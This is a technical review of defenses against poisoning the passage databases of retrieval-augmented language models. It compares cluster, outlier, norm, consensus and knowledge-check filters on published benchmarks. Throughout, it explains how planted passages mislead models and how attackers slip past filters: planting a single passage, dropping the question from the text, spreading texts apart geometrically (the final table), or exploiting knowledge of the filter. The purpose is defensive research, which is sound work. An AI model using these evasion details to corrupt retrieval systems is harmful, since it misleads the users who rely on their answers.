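Scanning the database in advance adds no delay to queries. This saves little time over a fast clustering step like TrustRAG's, but more over defenses that call a language model for every question. The operator also needs to clean the database only once, at least until its contents change.

A scan of the whole database can also find clusters that a query retrieves only in part. If an attacker plants five passages and only two reach the top five for a particular wording of the question, a filter on the search results can detect just one close pair. The scan covers all five passages, which can form a clique.

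CleanBase has no query to compare the passages with. A query-time filter only has to pick out the suspicious passages from a few on one topic, whereas CleanBase applies one threshold to every topic in the database. It can therefore remove legitimate groups of similar passages even if no attacker has targeted their topic, and those passages are then missing for every later question.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) examine this limit for filters that screen new passages as they arrive. Their similarity test caught tight groups of planted passages but not looser ones. They then trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using every geometric feature they could compute from the new passages and a set of reference queries. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms, the classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of comparable legitimate uploads, so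 it could hardly tell them apart.

Adding information about actual queries improved detection. Many different questions retrieve a legitimate set of new passages on a topic, while few besides the target question retrieve a planted set. A detector that combined this pattern with how recently the passages had arrived caught all the attacks on 300 target questions at the same false-alarm rate. The signal is weaker when the target question is popular.

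The 4.2% result depends on a demanding comparison, because Pathak and Sharma had placed the vectors of the legitimate uploads, which were groups of real passages, in the same sparsely covered regions as the attacks. When the legitimate uploads kept their natural positions, the classifier separated the attacks from them perfectly. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to CleanBase, which compares new passages with everything already stored. But like the classifier, CleanBase can't check whether anyone is asking about a cluster's topic.

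Another scanner, *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), needs no user question because it samples its own queries from across the database. It looks for hubs, passages that appear in the results for unusually many of these queries. This suits attacks that aim at a wide range of questions better than it suits PoisonedRAG, where each passage targets only one.

### Building the graph and keeping it current

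Comparing every pair of passages in Natural Questions would take 3.6 trillion comparisons, and doubling the database would quadruple that number. Large systems use approximate methods instead. *SOLANET* (Iwabuchi, Steil and colleagues, 2026) builds on an algorithm that assigns each vector random neighbors, then repeatedly checks the neighbors of those neighbors for closer matches. The work grows roughly as N^1.14, where N is the number of vectors, so doubling the database multiplies it by about 2.2. The paper reports building a neighbor graph of 100 million vectors in 1,207 seconds on one accelerator chip, and one of a billion vectors in 926 seconds on 32 chips.

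Those vectors had only 96 entries, compared with 768 for the passages in CleanBase's tests, so the same number of passages would take longer. Approximate methods also miss some neighbors. On smaller datasets, SOLANET found between about 80% and 99% of the true neighbors. A missing link can break a triangle, so CleanBase might miss more poisoned passages with an approximate graph.

The computation is still practical for many databases. CleanBase took one minute on FiQA's 57,638 passages, compared with 13 minutes for PromptGuard and more than ten hours for DataSentinel. Jin and colleagues report no times for the databases with millions of passages.

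The graph also has to be updated as the database changes. A new passage can enter the neighbor lists of old ones and complete a triangle with two passages that an attacker planted months earlier. Deleting a passage leaves gaps in other passages' lists. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with HNSW, a popular search graph. Adding entries to HNSW is easy, but programs usually mark entries as deleted without removing them, and searches slow down as these accumulate.

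Jin and colleagues' released code runs as a batch job that builds the graph, prunes it, finds the cliques and writes a cleaned database. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out that most studies of poisoning defenses likewise use fixed databases rather than ones that continuously receive new passages. In a growing database, poisoned passages can affect answers until the next scan, a weakness that Pathak and Sharma (2026) also describe in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. More frequent scans shorten this period but require more computation.

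## Does an unusual vector length or position give a poisoned passage away?

A filter that looks for outliers can in principle catch a single poisoned passage, whereas cluster filters need several. Unusual vector length exposes some poisoned passages, but only with certain attacks and encoders, and it can't help when every vector has length 1. Filters based on position have high reported detection rates, which depend on whether the filter defines normal using verified clean passages, a random sample or the other search results. Filters that use the other search results treat agreement among passages as a sign that they are clean, which is the opposite of how cluster filters interpret it.

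### Length as an advantage and a clue

A retriever that uses the dot product ranks passages by vector length times cosine with the question vector, so a long vector can outrank a shorter one that is closer in direction to the question's. In this example, the question vector has length 1.

| Passage | Norm | Cosine with the question | Dot product | Dot product with norms limited to 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
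| Honest | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The poisoned passage ranks first even though the clean passage's vector points in a direction closer to the question's. If the system shortens every vector longer than 1.75 to that length, the clean passage ranks first again.

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built passages of 50 tokens, or word pieces, to score highly on many questions at once with Contriever, a retriever that uses the dot product. A single passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of test questions from Natural Questions. With 50 passages, at least one reached the top 20 for 99.4% of questions.

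Because the passages had very large norms, the researchers tried clipping, which limits every norm to a maximum α:

p′ = p × min(‖p‖, α)/‖p‖.

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would lengthen long vectors instead of shortening them, but its results fit the formula above.

| Maximum norm | Questions with a poisoned passage in the top 20 | Retrieval accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
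| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 (same as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping vector norms at 1.75 stopped nearly the whole attack and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Clipping takes away the advantage of a long vector but doesn't identify or remove any passage, so a legitimate passage with a large norm stays in the database.

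The results cover one retriever, and Zhong and colleagues report no attack designed for clipped scores. They also warn that norms may reveal less when an attacker targets a narrower set of questions. PoisonedRAG is an extreme case because it targets one question at a time.

### Why norm checks work with some encoders and not others

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier paper as having shown that norm checks are ineffective, but the results of their own experiments were more mixed.

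The attack appends text, such as someone's personal details or a false diagnosis, to a medical question and plants the result in a medical database. With MedCPT, a biomedical retriever, and SPECTER, a scientific one, a check of vector length detected fewer than half of the poisoned passages in every test. With Contriever, it detected over 95%.

Xian and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from text length. Contriever gives longer texts larger norms, while MedCPT does not, and the poisoned passages differed in length from those the questions normally retrieve. The check on Contriever may therefore have been measuring text length. If so, an attacker could defeat it by writing passages of ordinary length.

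The two papers are therefore compatible. The 2023 passages had large norms because the attack maximized a dot product over many questions. Adding text to a single question does not favor large norms, so whether the norm looks unusual depends on the encoder.

When a system ranks passages by cosine similarity, vector length doesn't affect the ranking, so attackers have no reason to produce the unusually long vectors that a norm check could detect. If the system also scales all stored vectors to length 1, a norm check can't distinguish between them. In 2026, Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt a duplicate filter that included a norm test, and the test had no effect because every vector in their system had the same length.

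Switching to cosine makes a retriever designed around the dot product less accurate. Contriever's accuracy fell by 6.9 points in the 2023 test, about twice the loss from clipping norms at 1.75. An operator who wants to keep dot-product ranking therefore has a reason to clip norms, even if they never use norms for detection.

### Comparing a passage with a clean sample

Xian and colleagues propose a detector based on position instead. It starts from an observation about how embeddings change when someone appends text to a question. If q is the question's vector and the added text is about something else, the vector of the combined text is roughly

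x ≈ q + v, with q·v ≈ 0.

Adding text to a question shifts its vector from q to x = q + v, where v is at about a right angle to q, so the dot product q·x stays close to q·q. In one set of measurements with Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and adding text changed it by only 0.05 to 0.13. Cosine similarity falls more, because the shift lengthens the vector. If v is as long as q, the cosine between q and x falls from 1 to about 0.71.

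Clean passages lie much further from the question than poisoned ones. With Contriever, the angle between medical questions and the five best clean passages averaged about 70 degrees, and their dot product was 15% to 28% of the question's dot product with itself. MedCPT placed clean passages closer, with angles of 41 to 53 degrees and dot products of 45% to 69%. An attacker who includes the question in a passage can therefore easily outrank clean ones. Across 225 combinations of database, retriever, question set and added text, the poisoned passage ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of questions.

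Xian and colleagues reason that if clean passages are nearly at right angles to the question and poisoned ones stay close to it, poisoned passages should also be nearly at right angles to clean ones. Poisoned passages would then differ from clean ones in directions where clean ones rarely differ from each other. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so Xian and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural variation in each direction.

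The detector needs an anchor set, which is a collection of clean passages related to the questions that the operator wants to protect. Let μ be the average of the anchor vectors. A new passage with vector x receives the score

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The matrix Σ describes how much the anchors vary in each direction. In effect, the formula squares the passage's deviation in each direction, divides it by the anchors' variance in that direction, and adds up the results. If the anchors have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction but 25 in the second.

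Estimating these variances is difficult when vectors have hundreds of entries. If there are fewer anchors than entries, the anchors show no variation at all in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. The detector therefore blends the measured covariance matrix S with the average variance:

Σ = (1 − β)S + β (tr(S)/d) I.

Here d is the number of entries, tr(S)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the correction. In the example with two directions, a β of 0.01 reduces the larger contribution from 25 to about 17, and a β of 0.2 reduces it to about 2.3. A higher β therefore makes the score more like ordinary distance. In the tests, detection fell only slightly, from 99% at the lowest values of β to between 95% and 98% at 0.2.

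The detector flags a passage whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores. With MedCPT and SPECTER, it caught over 98% of the poisoned passages that the norm check mostly missed. It also caught over 95% of PoisonedRAG passages. These rates are all for medical questions. An appendix extends the attack to legal questions but gives no detection rates.

The threshold guarantees a 5% false removal rate only for the anchors. New clean passages will tend to score higher because the mean and variances were fitted to the anchors. Kumar and Sahaym found a large gap of this kind in DRS, a related detector that measures how far a passage departs from clean ones in the directions where clean ones vary least. They set its threshold to allow 1% false removals on clean calibration passages, but it removed 10.3% of clean passages in tests on four databases.

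The need for an anchor set also limits where the detector can work. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that it protects only a chosen set of questions. A hospital might maintain verified passages for common drug questions, but the operator of a general search system can't do so for every question a user might ask.

### Suspiciously close to the question

If poisoned passages lie much closer to the question than clean ones do, a filter could remove any passage that is too similar to the question. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense called RAGuard that includes such a check. RAGuard first retrieves more passages than the language model will read, then removes any that fail the similarity check or either of two tests based on perplexity.

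The similarity check computes

TS(R) = sim(E(Q), E(R)),

where E(Q) and E(R) are the embeddings of the question and the retrieved passage, and sim can be cosine similarity. It flags the passage if the value reaches the (1 − α) percentile of the scores in a random sample from the database. The paper gives 2.5% as an example of α.

A random sample is a poor standard for judging retrieved passages. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages, so roughly 67,000 of them lie in the top 2.5% by similarity to any given question, including all of the top 50 search results. If the filter uses the same similarity as the retriever, the published rule would reject every retrieved passage, poisoned or not. Cheng and colleagues may have calibrated the check differently in their experiments.

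When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt RAGuard, they set its thresholds using clean passages that the retriever had returned for other questions. The thresholds therefore compare a passage's closeness with that of other search results rather than random passages. Their version removed 9.8% of clean passages, almost exactly the 10% that the three tests together should remove.

They then tested how much RAGuard depends on the question appearing in the poisoned text. The filter missed 19.1% of the original PoisonedRAG passages, which begin with the question. When the researchers deleted the question and changed nothing else, the filter missed 76.3%, although the retriever still returned 93% of the passages. The deletion also affects the perplexity tests, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from the similarity check. Still, the result shows that a passage doesn't need to be unusually close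 to the question to be retrieved.

An attacker can therefore often succeed without the feature that the check looks for. A strict similarity limit could also remove the best legitimate passages, such as an encyclopedia entry that scores highly because it restates the question and answers it.

### A second embedding model

A white-box attacker fits a passage to one retriever, and the passage may not work on another. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages succeeded on less than 0.5% of questions against a similar retriever, and on none against a different family of retrievers. This suggests that a filter should examine search results with an encoder the attacker did not target.

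*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that uses this idea as its first layer. The system retrieves 50 passages with Contriever and computes new vectors for them with MiniLM, a small encoder with a different architecture. It scales the vectors to length 1, divides them into three groups with K-means and keeps only the largest group. If no group is clearly the largest, it keeps all the passages.

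A second layer removes passages whose first 20 tokens largely repeat the question. This layer compares words and doesn't use geometry. An optional third layer, which the next section covers, uses a language model. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions with five poisoned passages per question.

| Layers used | Black-box PoisonedRAG | White-box PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
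| Largest group only | 33% | 57% |
| Word overlap only | 4% | about 71% |
| Both | 3% | 53% |

Nearly all the protection against the black-box attack comes from the word check, which works because that attack's passages begin with the question. The geometric layer helps more against the white-box attack, but over half of those attacks still succeed.

Bin Munir and colleagues also tested whether the second encoder matters by replacing MiniLM with Contriever, the retriever's own encoder. The poisoned passages contained paraphrased questions, which the word check can't catch. The attack success rate was 32% with MiniLM and 33% with Contriever on Natural Questions, and 44% with MiniLM and 53% with Contriever on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers call this a negative result about their own design.

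The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit, however, because with 100 questions per set, the data are compatible with a true difference of 20 points on HotpotQA. The test also used black-box passages, which weren't fitted to Contriever. A passage that paraphrases the question should lie close to it in any good encoder's space, so a second encoder should do little to expose it. The white-box attack would be a fairer test of the idea.

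In the same experiment, the geometric layer separated poisoned passages from benign ones only roughly. On Natural Questions, it removed an average of 17 of the 50 passages per question. The number of poisoned passages that survived suggests it removed about half of the poisoned passages and about a third of the benign ones. Removing 17 passages at random would remove about 34% of each.

TRIS also fails when the system retrieves only five passages, with an ASR of 85% to 93%. The paper attributes this to K-means being unreliable with so few points. Another likely cause is a safety rule that returns the unfiltered results whenever the filters remove everything. Poisoned passages can fill all five places, and if they all repeat the question, the word check removes them and the safety rule brings them back.

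### A consensus among the search results

RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, uses the majority of the retrieved passages as its standard, so it doesn't need a clean sample. But it assumes the attacker has no access to the filter's encoder.

The method measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model that reads the question. It ignores the entries of that state that barely respond, and clips the norms of unusually large changes so that one extreme passage doesn't distort the average. It then subtracts the average from each passage's change to get a residual zᵢ.

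The center of the residuals is their geometric median, the point c with the smallest total distance to all of them:

c = argminₓ Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖.

For points on a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 but a median of 3, because an extreme value shifts the mean much more than the median. When Quan and colleagues replaced the geometric median with the mean, the attack success rate rose more than when they changed any other component.

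Each passage's distance from the consensus has two parts:

dᵢ = (1 − λ)(1 − cos(zᵢ, c)) + λ Lᵢ.

The first part measures how far the residual's direction is from the center. The second part, Lᵢ, is the average of 1 minus the cosine between zᵢ and each of its nearest neighbors. There are four neighbors when the system retrieves ten passages. The weight λ is larger when the neighbor distances vary more than the distances from the center. The language model then receives the half of the passages with the lowest dᵢ.

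In the main tests, one of ten retrieved passages was poisoned. With the Mistral-7B language model and black-box PoisonedRAG, the ASR fell from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Queries took about one second instead of half a second.

Always discarding half of the passages can reduce accuracy when none is poisoned. Without an attack, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA, while Mistral-7B's accuracy on MS MARCO stayed at 82%.

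### What RAGSentinel's certificate covers

Quan and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they call a certifiable guarantee. If its conditions hold, the passages selected for the language model include no poisoned ones and make up exactly half of the retrieved set, rounded up. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those passages contain the answer or that the model will answer correctly.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the k retrieved passages:

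- Fewer than half of them are poisoned.
- The residuals of the benign passages are close together, and their average is not zero.
- Every poisoned residual differs from every benign one by at least a minimum cosine distance, γ.

It also requires these quantities to satisfy several inequalities. One is that γ must exceed the largest cosine distance between two benign residuals. Another turns out to be very demanding. Let k′ be the number of poisoned passages, μ_b the average benign residual and Δ the largest straight-line distance between two benign residuals. The theorem requires

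‖μ_b‖ > kΔ/(k − 2k′).

Because the method has subtracted the overall average, μ_b depends on how far apart the two groups are. If m_b and m_p are the average changes for benign and poisoned passages before the subtraction, then

μ_b = (k′/k)(m_b − m_p).

Combining the two lines gives

‖m_b − m_p‖ > k²Δ / (k′(k − 2k′)).

For ten retrieved passages, the gap between the two groups' averages must therefore be more than 12.5 times the largest distance between any two benign passages if one or four are poisoned, and more than 8.3 times that distance if two or three are. Few searches are likely to return groups that are so clearly separated.

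The theorem also doesn't apply to a query with no poisoned passages, because k′ is then zero, which makes μ_b zero and violates the second assumption. An operator can't check the conditions for a real query, because that would require knowing which passages are poisoned.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can work even when they don't hold. The low ASR in the experiments suggests that it often does. The practical evidence for RAGSentinel therefore comes from those experiments rather than the certificate.

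Quan and colleagues make the broader claim that a false statement leaves a geometric trace that an attacker can't erase by rewording. Their experiments show that a passage stands out when it disagrees with most of the others, which is different from being false. If nine outdated passages name a former chief executive and one recent passage names the new one, the recent passage would probably stand out in the same way.

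### Should a filter distrust the cluster or the outlier?

Cluster filters and consensus filters can both remove poisoned passages from the same search results. If three of ten passages are poisoned and nearly identical, a cluster filter removes them because they form a tight group, and a consensus filter can remove them because the other seven outnumber them.

A cluster filter works only if the poisoned group is tighter than any honest group and large enough to count as a cluster, while a consensus filter works only if the poisoned group is smaller than the honest group.

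| Poisoned passages among ten | Filter that distrusts clusters | Filter that distrusts outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Fails, because the poisoned passages are too few to form a cluster | Can work, because the honest majority is large |
| 3 or 4 | Can work if the poisoned passages are tight enough | Becomes unreliable as poisoned passages support each other |
| 5 | Can work | Has no honest majority to rely on |
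| 6 or more | Can work, but leaves few honest passages | Fails, because it keeps poisoned passages and discards honest ones |

In experiments with five poisoned passages per question, GuardRAG, the cluster filter from Jiao and colleagues, usually put all the retrieved poisoned passages into one cluster. RAGSentinel relies on most retrieved passages being clean. With the same number of poisoned passages, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%, and the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one.

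With one or two poisoned passages out of ten, RAGSentinel's ASR stayed below 14% on all three question sets. With four, the ASR was already higher than the accuracy, although the other six passages were clean.

The neighbor part of the score helps explain why. Suppose the distance between two residuals, measured as 1 minus their cosine, is 0.10 if both are poisoned, 0.60 if both are benign and 1.20 if only one is poisoned. A benign passage then has an average distance of 0.60 from its four nearest neighbors. The average for a poisoned passage depends on how many other poisoned passages the attacker planted.

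| Poisoned passages among ten | Four nearest neighbors of a poisoned passage | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 benign | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 poisoned, 3 benign | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2 poisoned, 2 benign | 0.65 |
| 4 | 3 poisoned, 1 benign | 0.38 |
| 5 | 4 poisoned | 0.10 |

With three poisoned passages, the poisoned and honest passages score almost the same. With four, the poisoned passages appear to have more support than the honest ones, even though they are still a minority. Their tight clustering, which a cluster filter can detect, therefore helps them pass this part of a consensus filter.

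Cluster filters have the opposite weakness, because honest passages that state one fact in similar words can form a tighter group than the poisoned passages do, as the closest pair in the Macungie case did. A cluster filter would then remove the honest group, whereas a consensus filter would count the group's agreement as support.

Vector geometry alone can't show which of two conflicting groups of passages to trust. Suppose five retrieved passages give one answer, five give another, and the two groups are equally tightly clustered. The vectors would be the same whichever group was poisoned. A filter that receives only the vectors must make the same decision in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. It needs other evidence, such as the passages' sources or the answer a language model gives without the passages.

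An operator can help a consensus filter by retrieving more passages, because five poisoned passages are half of ten results but only a tenth of fifty. With one poisoned passage, RAGSentinel's ASR on Natural Questions was 5% when the system retrieved eight passages and 1% when it retrieved sixteen. The attacker can respond by planting more. Bin Munir and colleagues planted up to 20 passages per question against TRIS, which retrieves 50, and the ASR stayed at 4%. This doesn't show that majority filtering can withstand a larger attack, because the poisoned passages were still a minority and the word check could have removed most of them by itself.

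Direct comparisons between the two approaches are also hard to find. Attacks had similar success rates against TRIS and TrustRAG on two question sets, but on MS MARCO they succeeded 4% of the time against TRIS and 20% against TrustRAG. However, Bin Munir and colleagues describe TrustRAG as ranking passages by a learned trust score, which doesn't match the clustering stage that Zhou and colleagues published, so it is unclear whether the comparison tested a cluster filter.

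## What happens when only one retrieved passage is poisoned?

A cluster filter has almost nothing to detect when only one passage is poisoned. With one poisoned passage among five search results, TrustRAG's clustering stage removed very few of the poisoned passages. Most of the protection came from a second stage, in which the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge. One poisoned passage is also enough for a serious attack. In the same tests, the attack succeeded on 24% to 81% of questions when there was no defense.

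### Minimum cluster sizes

GuardRAG removes only clusters of at least three passages, so it can't remove a lone poisoned passage without also removing at least two benign ones.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when few poisoned passages reach the search results. Their main tests use three or five poisoned passages per question, and they report no results for one or two. GuardRAG still works well with three. With the Llama-2-13B language model, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 68% to 4% on Natural Questions and from 72% to 12% on MS MARCO. But the protection could end abruptly below three. If an attacker plants three passages and only two reach the top ten, those two alone are too few for GuardRAG to remove.

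CleanBase also needs three passages that are all linked to each other. It can flag a lone poisoned passage only if two benign passages are very similar both to it and to each other, in which case it flags them too. A possible exception is when an attacker plants one passage for each of several nearly identical questions, because those passages could form a group across the questions.

RAGDefender has no minimum cluster size, but this doesn't help much. If it correctly estimates that one passage is poisoned, it selects the most similar pair of passages and removes one of the two. It can remove the poisoned passage only if that passage is in the pair, and two clean passages that state the same fact may well be more similar to each other than the poisoned passage is to any other.

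TrustRAG puts a lone poisoned passage either in a group by itself, where there are no pairs to compare, or in a group with benign passages. Zhou and colleagues designed the word check to keep mixed groups, which leaves the poisoned passage for the second stage to handle.

Outlier filters don't have this limit and can in principle flag a lone passage.

### How much one passage achieves

Jin and colleagues argue that planting fewer passages to evade CleanBase makes an attack less successful. Zhou and colleagues' results without a defense show how large the drop can be. Each cell gives the ASR with one planted passage, then with five, in a system that retrieves five passages.

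| Language model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73% / 98% | 70% / 97% | 81% / 99% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51% / 88% | 43% / 93% | 68% / 97% |
| GPT-4o | 39% / 80% | 24% / 66% | 48% / 92% |

One poisoned passage is between about a third and four-fifths as effective as five, depending on the language model. Against Llama, one is nearly as effective as five, even though it may compete with four genuine passages.

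The number of retrieved passages probably matters too. In the RAGSentinel tests, one poisoned passage among ten often misled an undefended model. Bin Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 passages for each question from Natural Questions and used GPT-3.5 Turbo without a defense. One planted passage never succeeded, two succeeded on 47% of questions, and five succeeded on 66%. Dilution alone can't explain the jump from one passage to two, because two passages among fifty are almost as diluted as one. The paper doesn't explain it either, so the 0% is weak evidence that retrieving more passages makes a system safe from a single poisoned one.

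### TrustRAG with one poisoned passage in five

The table shows TrustRAG's results with one planted passage per question. The F1 scores and false removal rates are for the clustering stage with the BGE encoder. The ASR columns are for Llama 3.1-8B.

| Question set | F1 | False removal rate | ASR, no defense | ASR, clustering stage | ASR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 14% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
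| MS MARCO | 5.0 | 34% | 70% | 47% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 9.7 | 20% | 81% | 47% | 18% |

For comparison, a filter that removed every search result would have an F1 of about 33, because it would catch every poisoned passage and a fifth of the passages it removed would be poisoned. TrustRAG scores far lower because it removes few poisoned passages.

On HotpotQA, the lone poisoned passage reached the search results for every question, so the published rates allow a rough estimate of how often the filter removed it. They imply that the filter removed about 9% of the poisoned passages, roughly half the 20% rate for benign ones.

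Dropping the word check raises F1 on HotpotQA to 16.5, but the filter is no better at distinguishing poisoned passages from benign ones, removing about 29% of the poisoned passages and 56% of the benign ones. This version removes the more similar group, which usually consists of benign passages when only one passage is poisoned. Keeping mixed groups is therefore sensible, even though it results in a low F1.

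In a test on Natural Questions in which the planted texts included the question, clustering was much less effective against one planted text per question than against two. With one, clustering reduced the planted texts' share of the search results only from 19.8% to 19.0%, compared with a drop from 39.8% to 0% with two.

Without a defense, five poisoned passages always did better than one. Against the clustering stage alone, five succeeded on only 6% or 7% of questions with Llama, while one succeeded on about half, which gives the attacker a reason to insert only one.

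### An unexplained fall in attack success

The clustering stage lowers the attack success rate on Llama by 23 to 34 percentage points, even though it removes almost none of the poisoned passages. Accuracy also rises, from 26% to 43% on Natural Questions. These results are odd because the stage removes some benign passages, which should make the attack easier. Zhou and colleagues don't explain these results.

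The effect varies by language model. With GPT-4o, the ASR fell from 39% to 35% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 46% on HotpotQA, and stayed at 24% on MS MARCO. With Mistral, it fell by 11 and 14 points on the first two datasets and rose by one point on MS MARCO.

The effect of clustering also varies with the attack. On Natural Questions with Llama, the clustering stage lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a single-passage prompt injection attack from 93% to 52%. For Adversarial Decoding, an attack that produces readable planted texts, the ASR fell only from 56% to 52%, and on MS MARCO it rose from 44% to 52%.

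One possible explanation is that the defended and undefended systems faced different planted texts. The paper states that all its experiments use texts without the question. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned a lone text of this kind for only about 54% of questions, yet the undefended attack success rate was 73%. The retriever returned texts that included the question almost every time, so the undefended test may have used those instead.

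This can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR fell from 81% to 47% on HotpotQA even though the lone passage always reached the results in both versions. The two systems may also have used different prompts, which could affect Llama more than GPT-4o. The detection figures are no evidence that clustering caused the fall.

### Checking passages against the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG's second stage reads what the passages claim, which geometry can't do. It has three steps:

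1. The language model writes a short passage that answers the question from memory, or states that it doesn't know.
2. It compares this passage with the retrieved ones, groups the information that agrees, and discards passages that conflict or seem irrelevant.
3. It chooses between its own answer and the one that the remaining passages support.

A lone poisoned passage is easier to handle in this stage than in the clustering stage, because it contradicts what the model learned in training, if that includes the answer, and often the other retrieved passages too. With both stages, Llama's accuracy was 82% on Natural Questions, 83% on MS MARCO and 66% on HotpotQA.

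An ablation shows how much each part contributes when one passage is poisoned. The figures are again ASR with Llama.

| Version of TrustRAG | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Without clustering | 18% | 11% | 34% |
| Without the passage from memory | 34% | 35% | 32% |

On two of the three datasets, the model's memory matters much more than clustering. On the third, HotpotQA, removing either has about the same effect. The apparent benefit of clustering there is again doubtful because the filter removed only about 9% of the poisoned passages. In a similar test with Mistral, using planted texts that included the question, clustering lowered the attack success rate by only two to five points.

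The second stage requires three calls to the language model instead of one. For 100 queries from Natural Questions, it added 7.3 seconds to the total time on Zhou and colleagues' hardware.

Its protection also depends on what the model learned in training. Llama answers only 38% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval, and attacks succeed most often with this model and dataset. GPT-4o answers 64% of them correctly without retrieval, and its ASR with both stages was 6%. However, many operators use retrieval to supply information that the model lacks, such as recent news or a company's internal documents, and on those questions the model has no memory to check a false passage against.

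Even the complete system is weaker against one planted passage than against five. With Llama, attacks using five passages succeeded on 2% of Natural Questions, 5% of MS MARCO questions and 4% of HotpotQA questions, all lower than the rates for one. Later tests by other researchers were much less favorable. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) found that five kinds of single-document attack succeeded about half the time on average against TrustRAG.

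### TRIS's consistency layer

The optional third layer of TRIS also relies on the model's knowledge. The model first answers the question without any passages. It then summarizes each passage's claim and classifies it as agreeing with that answer, contradicting it or uncertain. The layer removes a passage only if it strongly contradicts the answer and doesn't look like a legitimate update. Because the layer checks each passage separately, it doesn't depend on finding a pattern across several poisoned passages.

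Bin Munir and colleagues tested this layer against the paraphrased texts that evade TRIS's word check. On Natural Questions, adding the layer lowered the ASR from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, it reduced the average number of poisoned passages that passed the filters from 2.55 to 1.22.

A query that uses this layer takes 16 to 19 seconds, compared with about 0.35 seconds for one that uses only the first two layers. An operator can limit the delay by running the layer only when the first two disagree, which happened for 21% of HotpotQA queries.

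These tests used five planted passages per question, so they don't measure how well the layer handles a single one. The test with a single passage doesn't measure this either, because the attack never succeeded in that test, even without a defense.

The consistency layer may also work less well without clustering. Against ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG, the consistency layer alone left the ASR at 68%, compared with 67% for no defense. Clustering alone lowered it to 33%, and the two together lowered it to 11%. Checking each passage separately seems to have helped little until another layer had removed some of the poisoned ones. Clustering may not be able to remove a lone poisoned passage.

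Like TrustRAG's second stage, the layer depends on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. It returned no verdict on any of them and kept every passage it examined. This avoids removing accurate news that is missing from the training data, but it would also let through a lone false report that the earlier layers had missed.

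## Can attackers avoid detection by varying their texts, and what does it cost them?

An attacker who plants a single text can get past cluster filters but has no other texts to reinforce the false answer. Attackers can also plant several texts that don't resemble each other. In tests by the filters' own designers, simple rewording helped attackers slightly or moderately, while detailed knowledge of the filter helped them much more. With that knowledge, attackers got 96% of their passages past CleanBase and 28% past GuardRAG.

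Each of the attacker's texts has to lie close enough to the question for the retriever to return it, and all the texts have to support the same false answer. Both requirements tend to make the texts alike, so moving them apart may make them harder to retrieve or less convincing.

### How much room does the geometry leave?

Closeness to the question restricts the attacker only when it is extreme. Two texts that each have a cosine c with the question can have a cosine with each other as low as 2c² − 1. GuardRAG's distance threshold never exceeds 0.702, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.754, so two groups of texts with a larger average distance between them can't merge. Setting the earlier formula for two passages, c² + (1 − c²)(a·b), below 0.754 gives

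a·b < (0.754 − c²) / (1 − c²).

Here a·b measures how similar the texts are apart from their match with the question. For five texts, its average can't fall below −0.25.

| Cosine of each text with the question | a·b must be below | Possible for five texts? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.53 | No |
| 0.90 | −0.30 | No |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | Yes |

Five poisoned texts can differ enough from one another to avoid detection until their cosine similarity to the question reaches about 0.90, and retrieval rarely requires so close a match. In Xian and colleagues' medical tests, the best clean passages had similarities of about 0.34 with one encoder and 0.60 to 0.75 with another. A poisoned text only has to outrank passages like these. GuardRAG uses a different encoder, so the comparison is rough.

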